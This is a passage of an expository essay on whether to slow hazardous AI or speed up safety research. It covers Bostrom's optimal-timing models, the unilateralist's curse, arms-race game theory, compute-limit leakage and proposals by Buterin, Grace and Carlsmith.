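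Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, divide people in the same way. Some of the people Nielsen talked to considered them protective because they might help humans keep up with advanced AI. Others considered them dangerous because a company or government might use them to influence or even control the user. Opinion can also shift a long way over time, even about AI. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote.

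Nielsen acknowledged that some technologies are easy to classify. Flame-retardant building materials, for example, clearly make people safer. Classification is harder when it depends on the long-run effects of new technologies, which are what the principle is meant to address. Nielsen recommended that people with different outlooks assess each line of work independently and reassess it regularly. That would help with work like RLHF, which looked more like a pure safety project in 2017 than after ChatGPT.

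The mathematician John von Neumann made a more radical objection in 1955, which Clancy (2024) quotes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Von Neumann thought technologies and the sciences behind them were so intertwined that, in the long run, nobody could suppress one without ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, which he thought could keep a subject apart from open science for perhaps five years. He expected that an attempt to divide useful from harmful subjects would probably fail within a decade.

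Clancy pointed out that this is a large concession. If AI may soon transform society, a few years in which protective work gets ahead could be very valuable. Von Neumann's argument against permanent suppression is strong, but differential technological development requires only delay.

Nielsen's view of nuclear power supports both sides of this argument. He thought that public opposition had probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. So people can hold back a technology with commercial potential. But the opposition slowed nuclear development in general, and may well have blocked some safe technologies along with the dangerous ones.

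### Which half suffers more from mistakes

Slowing may seem riskier than speeding up whenever people can't reliably tell dangerous technologies from protective ones, and the two-date example gives this view some support. If a government mistakes the protection for a danger and slows it to 0.8 of its speed, the protection arrives in 10 years and the gap between the danger and the protection grows from 3 years to 5. If it mistakes the danger for a protection and speeds it up by a factor of 1.25, the danger arrives in 4 years and the gap grows only to 4. A mistaken restriction also binds everyone it covers, whereas other funders can still support the right project if one makes a bad grant.

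Nobody can withdraw a discovery once others have copied it, whereas a government can lift a restriction, although it can't recover the lost years. If Christiano's critics are right about RLHF, no later decision by OpenAI could have undone its effect on investment.

When a policy can't distinguish protective from hazardous technology, its effect on the gap between them depends on Yudkowsky's premise that protective work is mostly sequential. If neither kind of work is especially sequential, speeding up both narrows the gap and slowing both widens it. If most protective work is sequential, as in the recession example, adding resources to both widens the gap and cutting them narrows it. So being unable to separate the technologies isn't by itself a reason to prefer speeding both up.

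Slowing AI may require less sorting of safety research from capability research than speeding up safety does. A funder has to decide, project by project, whether something like RLHF is safety research. A limit on the computing power used to train new models doesn't require that decision. Carlsmith noted that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which makes such a limit easier to enforce. Safety researchers could still study existing models and use them as assistants. But the case for the limit would depend on a single judgment, that stronger models add more danger than protection. If that judgment were wrong, the limit would delay the protection for everyone.

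## What delay costs and who may impose it

If stronger AI models add more danger than protection, it would be better if they arrived later, but it doesn't follow that any particular company, foundation or government is entitled to delay them. A court may take away a reckless driver's licence, but his neighbours may not slash his tyres, even if that would make the street safer. Whether someone may delay AI models likewise depends on who they are, what means they use and whom they affect, as well as on whether the outcome would be better.

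Whether delay would lead to better outcomes is hard to judge because people lose something by waiting. Gan counted the services that one laboratory's customers would go without. The loss would be far larger if advanced AI could cure most diseases or let civilization spread to other stars. How much that loss matters depends on whose lives count, and Bostrom has calculated it under two views of that question.

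### Counting future generations

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with the case against delay. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people around other stars. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that nothing matters more than speed.

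Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Extinction would lose the whole future. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, one percent of it is 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

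For anyone who accepts this view, the lost benefits of AI are almost irrelevant to whether to slow it down. But in Gan's scenario, a slowdown can raise the total risk if safety research achieves little, and on Bostrom's 2003 view even a tiny increase would be a reason not to slow down.

### Counting people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

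He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

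People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest version of this model, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

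Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worth it at first, but the gain shrinks as the risk falls. The gain and loss become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, they become equal after only 8.1 months.

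The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

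Faster safety research can shorten or lengthen the best delay, depending on the initial risk. At an initial risk of 50 percent, raising the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 50 percent cuts the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9. At an initial risk of 20 percent, the same improvement lengthens it from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by more. So even someone who cares only about people now alive can have more reason to slow AI when safety research speeds up.

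The short waits depend on an unrealistic death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people. The number who actually die is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is slightly under 0.8 percent. The model overstates deaths in the near future because it gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, although most people with decades left are in little danger this year. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate in the same formula raises the best wait from 8.1 months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

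Bostrom's own variations also change this result considerably. If people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the wait lengthens from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait disappears. Across most of his variations, though, waits of many decades are rarely best for people now alive, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

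### Why the two calculations disagree

In the 2026 model, if the risk starts at 50 percent, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would lower it by nearly 2 percentage points. By the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, that reduction would justify a delay of more than 18 million years, but in the 2026 model it doesn't justify the one year, because about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch.

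The two calculations differ because only the first counts future generations. Extinction would destroy all of them, whereas old age kills individuals and leaves the future intact. The second calculation counts only people who already exist, and for them dying of old age before the launch is about as bad as dying in a catastrophe caused by it. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. In 2026 he left the interests of future generations for later work, so he wasn't retracting his earlier results.

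In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that the 2026 model leaves out much of what living people want. He cares about future generations himself, and he thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. That's a fair objection to using the model alone as a guide to policy, but anybody who gives some weight to people now alive still has to count those who would die waiting for a cure. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to lose from a long wait.

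### When to pause

Bostrom's advice in 2026 was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build a superintelligent system, then pause briefly before they put it into full use. He expects researchers to learn much faster once they can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work.

In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year until the system is ready in five years. Researchers then lower it at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months and 25 percent a year for another year, after which progress slows again. The best pause lasts 1.3 years. If developers could also choose when the system is ready, they would do best to have it immediately and study it for about four years before launch. Bostrom's advice is therefore an odd mixture of the two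 halves of the principle, because it favours slowing the launch of hazardous AI but speeding up the capability research that leads to it.

Gan finds that the best pause comes at the start instead. The two disagree partly because in Bostrom's model AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for years. Gan counts the danger from the latest AI model during the pause. Bostrom did consider that nearly finished systems might make the world more dangerous, but in the version he calculated, this only doubles the ordinary death rate. His advice therefore works only if developers can contain a system before they know how to make it safe.

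He also warned that none of his models supports a particular policy, because nobody can set the date directly. A pause might, for instance, come too early and discredit later pauses, or it might exempt military work and so shift AI research into secret programmes.

### Delaying a technology that people want

Toby Ord's reason for speeding up protective technologies is that preventing risky ones may be too difficult. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress, replied that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely, not prevent them.

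Crawford thinks technology tends to create risk by default, because developers usually aim at power, speed or efficiency. He also thinks people have to get better at foreseeing dangers. When X-rays were new, people worried that men would see through women's clothes, but nobody worried about burns or cancer. He much prefers differential technological development to slowing progress in general.

His objection applies to preventing a technology, but not to delaying it. A regulator may keep a new medicine off the market until the trials are over because patients will want to take it safely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar delay in research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they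 could settle how to do it safely. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975, and the research went ahead. Crawford's X-ray example also supports this kind of delay, because if people tend to worry about the wrong danger, it helps to find the real one while few people are exposed to it.

But a delay can become prevention without anyone intending it. Bostrom imagines that the people who control the launch of superintelligence are always fairly young and healthy, so they prefer to wait a few more decades. After those decades, their similarly young and healthy successors prefer to wait too. Crawford's objection is therefore a serious one against a pause with no stated condition for ending it.

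People also don't stop wanting what the delayed technology would have given them. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of nuclear power, whose opponents weren't campaigning for coal. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delays to nuclear power meant that people burned more coal. The essay concludes only that there are risks on both sides, not that holding a technology back is always worse.

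### Whose consent each half needs

A foundation needs money and a willing researcher to speed up safety research, but to slow a company's capability research it needs a law, the company's agreement or some form of pressure, such as a boycott. This difference helps explain why people with no public authority prefer to fund safety research.

But the difference comes from interfering with other people's work, which slowing doesn't always do. A company can slow its own research without asking its rivals. Continuing that research also affects other people. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the driver needs the passengers'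 permission to jump.

In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström argued that building superintelligence needs permission too. He conceded that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thought developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution can currently hold such a vote. Supporters of a long worldwide pause would face a similar demand if the pause kept life-saving treatments from people who want them. Most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to cure them, so developers probably have the heavier burden. At the least, the fact that a foundation has no right to stop a company doesn't show that the company has a right to endanger everyone else.

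### When one mistaken actor is enough

Requiring consent also protects against mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can alone take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits.

Let *V* be the true value of the action, and suppose that each of *N* people estimates it with a random error. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of them thinks the action beneficial is

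*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. Suppose that five laboratories are deciding whether to release a model that would do one unit of harm, and that their errors are typically about one unit too (technically, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1). Each laboratory has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one does so is 58 percent, and with ten laboratories it would be 82 percent.

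Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

The curse applies equally to speeding up a technology that somebody wrongly thinks is protective. If five foundations can each fund a project that would in fact help attackers more than defenders, the chance that at least one will fund it is again 58 percent. Being able to speed up a technology without anyone else's agreement is therefore a weakness as well as a great convenience. The weakness is less serious when a mistaken grant adds only a little to a large field, but it is as serious as in Austin's case when a single success is enough to cause the harm, for instance if the project leads to a published method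 that anyone can copy.

Joint slowing has the opposite problem, because any one laboratory can block a pause that needs all five. If the pause would do one unit of good, the chance that at least one laboratory misjudges it and stays out is also 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as part of the curse and compare them to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. People who act separately will therefore release too many dangerous models, fund too many misguided projects, and agree on too few useful pauses.

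A funder can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by demanding better evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues consider people who could each take an action that they initially think is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. They find that with two people, each should act only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 units, and with four, only when it exceeds one unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also rejects the idea that the curse afflicts everyone who acts alone, regardless of how they reason.

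People can also defer to a law or a majority vote. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take an action may leave out people who thought it harmful and so never acquired the ability. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this bias, because it would exclude anyone who decided years ago that advanced AI models were too dangerous to build.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much deference. Bostrom and his coauthors conceded that lone dissidents brought about much of what people now consider progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that the successes may be more memorable, or that past societies discouraged independent action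 so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right level. History is also a poor guide to extinction, since humanity has survived all its past mistakes.

### Four tests for slowing

None of these authors offers a single standard for deciding when to slow a technology, but their arguments suggest four conditions:

1. The technology adds more risk than it removes.
2. Slowing it would still improve the order of arrival after allowing for side effects, such as more dangerous substitutes, work that moves elsewhere and longer exposure to existing dangers.
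3. Speeding up the protection would not be enough by itself.
4. Whoever slows the technology has authority over the people whose work they restrict.

Speeding up protection should come first because it usually restricts nobody and doesn't postpone AI's benefits. It might still not be enough, because some protective work takes a fixed amount of time and developers may respond to safer models by launching them sooner. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, noted that people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

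A proposal can meet all four conditions and still delay AI for too long. How long a delay is justified depends on how much weight people alive today should have compared with future generations, a moral question that AI research will not answer.

#### A company that pauses its own work

A company has clear authority to stop training its own models, subject to its contracts and duties to shareholders. It also knows more than outsiders about how its latest model behaves, though it has a financial reason to believe the next one is safe.

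The main difficulty with a pause by one company is that other companies carry on. Suppose the danger is due in 5 years and the protection in 8, and a rival is three months behind the leading company. If the leading company stops for good and the rival doesn't, the danger arrives only three months later, and the period without protection shrinks from 3 years to 2 years and 9 months. If the rival is more careless, the pause could make things worse. The benefit would be larger if the leading company moved its chips to safety research and shared the results, or persuaded the rival to stop as well.

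Bostrom nevertheless considers this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no enforcement and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He put the leader's advantage at a few months at most, so the pause would be short. It is easiest to justify just before a dangerous step, when a few months of testing could reveal a serious fault.

Because the company restricts nobody else, it doesn't need to show that faster safety research would fail. It could also take computing power from customers instead of from capability research, but if it isn't sure that this would be enough, it may choose to be careful.

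#### A government that imposes a pause

A government can stop every company on its territory, so a pause doesn't let the nearest domestic rival take the lead. That reach also makes its mistakes more damaging. It has to show that the technology adds risk, usually with less information than the companies have. It also has to show that spending more on safety research, which it is well placed to do, wouldn't be enough.

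The side effects are harder to control. If foreign laboratories are a year behind, even a perfectly enforced domestic halt narrows the gap in the example from 3 years to 2 at best. Bostrom adds that a pause may be harder to end if it results from a political movement against AI itself than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks allowing development once companies meet safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but officials could struggle to write precise enough standards.

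A legislature has authority to restrict dangerous work within its borders, just as it licenses drivers and medicines. That authority is stronger when the law also applies to military laboratories, sets conditions for ending a pause and lets the people it affects challenge it. The authority doesn't extend to laboratories abroad, so a pause covering several countries needs an agreement among their governments. Bostrom suggests a limited agreement for when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and about to develop dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle. Each government would restrict only the laboratories its own laws cover.

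## Why many supporters back only faster safety work

Many supporters of differential technological development would rather governments fund safety work without slowing other AI research, even where they have clear authority to slow it. Their reasons are mostly predictions, some better than others, about what would happen if someone tried to slow AI. Hardly any of their reasons contradict the principle itself.

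### Who wants what

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, is a prominent advocate of speeding up defences. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #27*, he argued in a 2023 essay that technology is often great for humanity but that AI could be an exception. He wanted people to respond by building defences instead of governments taking control of AI. These defences included better cybersecurity, protection against pandemics and sturdier physical infrastructure.

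Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained that the name of his approach is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He illustrated it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042 that ends without anyone having to hold back research. A day after scientists identify the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing special because their buildings already filter the air. About 60 percent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the disease is gone within two months.

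Buterin objected to slowing technology down because technology and growth have on balance done people enormous good, and delay would deprive them of more. He also argued that a slowdown would be unstable in any society that isn't totalitarian, because whoever cheats the most gets ahead. He granted that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but thought it "cannot work forever".

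The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They told him that the defences he proposed would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if it were three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, people would also have to "slow down the bad". Buterin admitted that he had offered no strategy for this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

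His preferred remedy was legal liability for the users of an AI that does serious damage, and for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This is regulation, but it would work largely by speeding up defences, because owners would have a strong reason to secure their equipment.

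Buterin would go further, to what he called a soft pause, only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The world would be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies all sign an authorization every week. The signatures wouldn't refer to particular machines, so the bodies could keep all of the hardware running or none of it. Buterin was proposing to build this mechanism in advance and use it if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. He still put most of his hopes in defence, but he no longer rejected slowing AI.

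Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Her definition of slowing covered reducing AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting particular kinds of work until someone can show that they are safe. She guessed that some such measures would be good, but mainly wanted people to consider them.

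Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold nearly the opposite of the view that only safety research is worth backing. By Carlsmith's account of their 2025 book, they want to stop advanced AI development and use the time to make humans more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can solve alignment later. Their institute wrote in 2024 that both men thought humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". Their position would rule out much of the work to speed up safety research, although Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research.

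Carlsmith supports both slowing hazardous AI and speeding up safety work. He thinks a wiser civilization would restrain AI development a good deal as it approached transformative systems, and he wants ours to at least have that option. But he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research to campaign for a ban. He thinks it is well worth trying to make AI systems safe even if alignment turns out to be hard, especially systems that could automate alignment research.

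It is hard to say how many supporters of differential technological development want only to speed up safety work. Grace relied on her own conversations and warned that she had seen the AI safety community through a "one-person window". Some members of that community say that slowing AI became a much more common aim around the time she published. She also cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, but that estimate doesn't show what researchers want done about the risk. A survey of how fast they want AI to advance wouldn't settle the question either, since most AI researchers have never endorsed differential technological development. It is fair to say that many of the people Grace wrote about in 2022 wanted only faster safety work, but there is no good basis for saying that most supporters did then or do now.

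### Bans that leak

Bostrom conceded in 2002 that people can evade a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. How much this matters depends on the technology. He thought an imperfectly enforced rule might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines that can spread through the natural environment.

People tend to forget that his claim was limited to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories. Advanced AI currently needs large factories to make its chips, which come from a few companies, and data centres that use a great deal of power to run them. By Bostrom's own test, today's AI should be easier to restrict than most of the technologies he had in mind.

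Nielsen thought Bostrom was too dismissive of partial solutions. He wrote that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar, but that he is still better off with them. One of his examples was ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, used to print the patterns on computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed the company to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy. He didn't doubt that somebody could copy it, but thought it might take well over a decade.

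Nielsen's other example was nuclear power, where public opposition made some kinds of reactor too costly to develop. He argued that public feeling and regulation can change a technology's commercial potential. This was his reply to the possible objection that these reactors had no large commercial potential and so don't count against Bostrom.

Grace listed other valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including fracking, geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning. Countries have mostly refrained from genetically modifying people without an explicit agreement, and a scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. She also cited vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

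The strep A case is good evidence that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it's also a warning, because that technology was protective. Grace's list isn't a fair sample, because she was looking for technologies that people had slowed, so it would leave out any that spread in spite of a ban. Still, anyone who says that restraint never works has to explain a long list of exceptions. Grace also pointed out that progress can be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

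In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a version of the leak argument for AI, which Grace quoted. He wrote that graphics chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the powerful developers all hold back, this "just delays this time limit". Removing the limit would require stopping both hardware and software progress worldwide. Others take the same premise, that partial bans leak, as a reason to give up on slowing AI, whereas Yudkowsky came to favour a more complete stop. The premise doesn't show which of them is right.

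#### How fast a limit on computing power leaks

Carlsmith cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half.

By the same estimate, algorithms would become eight times as efficient during a two-year soft pause of the kind Buterin proposes. If the world had cut its computing power by 90 percent, the remaining computers could by then do 80 percent as much as all of them did before the cut, so the pause would hardly be slowing AI. After a 99 percent cut, they could do 8 percent as much. The depth of the cut therefore matters at least as much as its length, and a 90 percent cut, the low end of Buterin's range, looks too weak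 for the full two years.

This probably overstates the leak, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a pause would deprive them of much of it. Automated research, however, could make the leak larger. The estimate is also very uncertain. It ranges from 5 to 14 months for each halving, so a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

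Algorithms are also much harder to police than chips. A government may be able to see that a rival isn't building data centres, but not see what a few dozen of its researchers are working on. Carlsmith compares this to the convention against biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification and didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme for years. He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer, but doubts it could do so for decades.

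A delay of a few years would be useful. If the danger is five years away and the protection is eight, a ban that holds for three years and then fails completely would still delay the danger until the protection is ready. Buterin thought that even one year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. He gave no evidence for that figure, but people would plausibly do more safety research per year during an emergency, in which case a pause would speed up protection as well as slow the danger.

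A rule can also miss its targets because the technology changes. Buterin gave the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for a reported $6 million, and the costs of some newer models were shifting from training them to running them. Grace was less troubled by clumsy rules. She argued that regulators who don't understand a broad field routinely slow it without meaning to, so clumsy rules are enough if slowing it is the only aim. She is probably right that such rules can slow a field, but they may also slow safety research, and would then do less to help safety technology arrive before hazardous AI.

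Others fear the opposite, that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance that society will impose a ban that is permanent in practice, and compares it to restrictions on work with human genomes that governments may never lift. Grace found this so implausible that she wasn't sure how to answer it. A pause that is widely evaded is unlikely to last forever, so the two fears partly offset each other. But both could come true if law-abiding companies obey an endless ban while a secret military programme ignores it.

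The disagreement over leaks is a factual one about how long a restriction would hold and whether protection would arrive in the meantime. The principle requires only delay, so a ban's leaks are not an objection to it.

### A rival who doesn't slow down

The usual worry is that a slowdown would bind the most careful developers more than the others, who would then overtake them. Grace attributes one version of this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States, and mainly the companies there that are friendliest to safety. People who had ignored the campaign would then build the most dangerous AI. Buterin added that governments would by default exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

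This worry draws on the idea of an arms race. Grace described such a race as a game in which each of two countries decides whether to build weapons. A country that builds loses one unit, and a country with more weapons than its rival takes ten units from the rival. Building therefore leaves a country with a gain of 9 instead of nothing if its rival doesn't build, and a loss of 1 instead of 10 if its rival does. Each country is better off building whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither built than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

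She then changed the game to resemble AI. If either country builds, there's a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 units, and otherwise the winner takes 10 units from the loser as before. Each country now does best by matching its rival. A country that builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, so it should hold back if its rival does. If its rival builds, it can expect to lose 6 units by building and 10 by not building, so it should build too.

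With Grace's payoffs, the game is an arms race again if the chance of doom is below 45 percent, and nobody should build if it is above 90 percent. She stressed that the numbers were made up and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of some research. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a country should hold back when its rival does as long as the chance of doom is above about 8 percent. That threshold is within the median surveyed researcher's range of 5 to 10 percent, so the arms-race model stops applying at much lower risk than people might expect.

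#### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith made the same point with an example of two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the world that follows. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and the rival shapes the world if humanity survives. If neither of you rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the value of the world that follows is somewhere between those of the other two.

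Suppose you value a world shaped by your country at 1, a world shaped by your rival at 0.5, and extinction at 0. Carlsmith gives no figure for what happens if both sides rush, so suppose each is then equally likely to finish first.

| Your country | Your rival | Chance of extinction | Expected value to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 10% | 0.675 |
| Rushes | Goes slowly | 50% | 0.50 |
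| Rushes | Rushes | 55% | 0.35 |
| Goes slowly | Rushes | 60% | 0.20 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether that means rushing (0.35 against 0.20) or going slowly (0.675 against 0.50). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to, and will otherwise settle for a hare. A treaty would only have to convince each country that the other was going slowly, without forcing either to act against its own interests.

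The result depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If you think a world run by your rival would be worth less than a ninth of one run by your own country, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The result also depends on how much safer it would be to go slowly. If a rival's world is worth half of yours, going slowly has to bring the chance of extinction below a third before you would pass up rushing alone. So people who expect little from safety research should also expect less cooperation, because there would be less to gain from it.

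Carlsmith cautions that a government that doesn't think AI is dangerous will rush to build it whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement. One such government is enough to make joint restraint fail. But he also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that expects its rivals to rush has a reason to rush too. Grace was more hopeful about spreading the belief that AI is dangerous. She pointed out that no treaty was needed to stop people eating sand, because they know it isn't worth eating. If AI really is likely to kill its makers, good information might do much to discourage them from building it.

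#### Helping the rival to be safe

A cautious developer may have a better option than racing even when its rival won't stop. Grace explored this in a spreadsheet model with assumptions that seem to favor racing. Two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and the rival puts everything into capabilities. If the cautious developer does the same, it has an even chance of finishing first, and if it puts everything into safety, it has no chance. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the cautious developer to spoil a good outcome.

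In the model, though, the cautious developer does best by putting everything into safety. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, so it can bring the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace thought the model crude and used it only to show that intuition is a poor guide here. The model also assumes that the rival adopts other people's safety methods, which a reckless rival might not do. But a company that left the race to work only on safety would follow both halves of the principle, slowing its own capability research and speeding up everyone's safety research.

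Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that authoritarian governments could gain lasting military and economic dominance if democracies slow down and they don't. He thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. Under an agreement that covers both sides, somebody has to examine each country's most sensitive methods to decide when it may take the next step. If the inspectors include citizens of a rival power, each country will assume that its secrets leak. Leaks would end the leader's advantage and speed up any illicit project. This is less of a problem for a domestic regulator, which is one reason Carlsmith is more optimistic about national laws than about treaties.

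In reply to the usual argument about China, Grace suggested that if the United States would gladly slow down but can't because China would keep going, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. People tend to ask only what their own country or community can do, and miss options open to others.

Most of the dispute about races is therefore about facts, such as how dangerous AI is, how careful the rival is and what it believes. Part of it is about values, because people disagree about how much worse it would be to live under a rival's rules. Neither disagreement is about the principle itself. If slowing would hand the lead to somebody more reckless, it wouldn't improve the order in which technologies arrive, so the principle wouldn't justify it.

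### The power to enforce a slowdown

Carlsmith's main concern about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power, and he worries about this much more internationally than domestically. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them or limiting production to one company. A national AI regulator could likewise halt or allow development without owning any powerful AI. But there is no neutral party to do this job between hostile states. Governments might then merge all advanced AI work into one international project, or a single country might use its military superiority to impose limits on the rest. In either case, those who enforced the slowdown would also control the technology.

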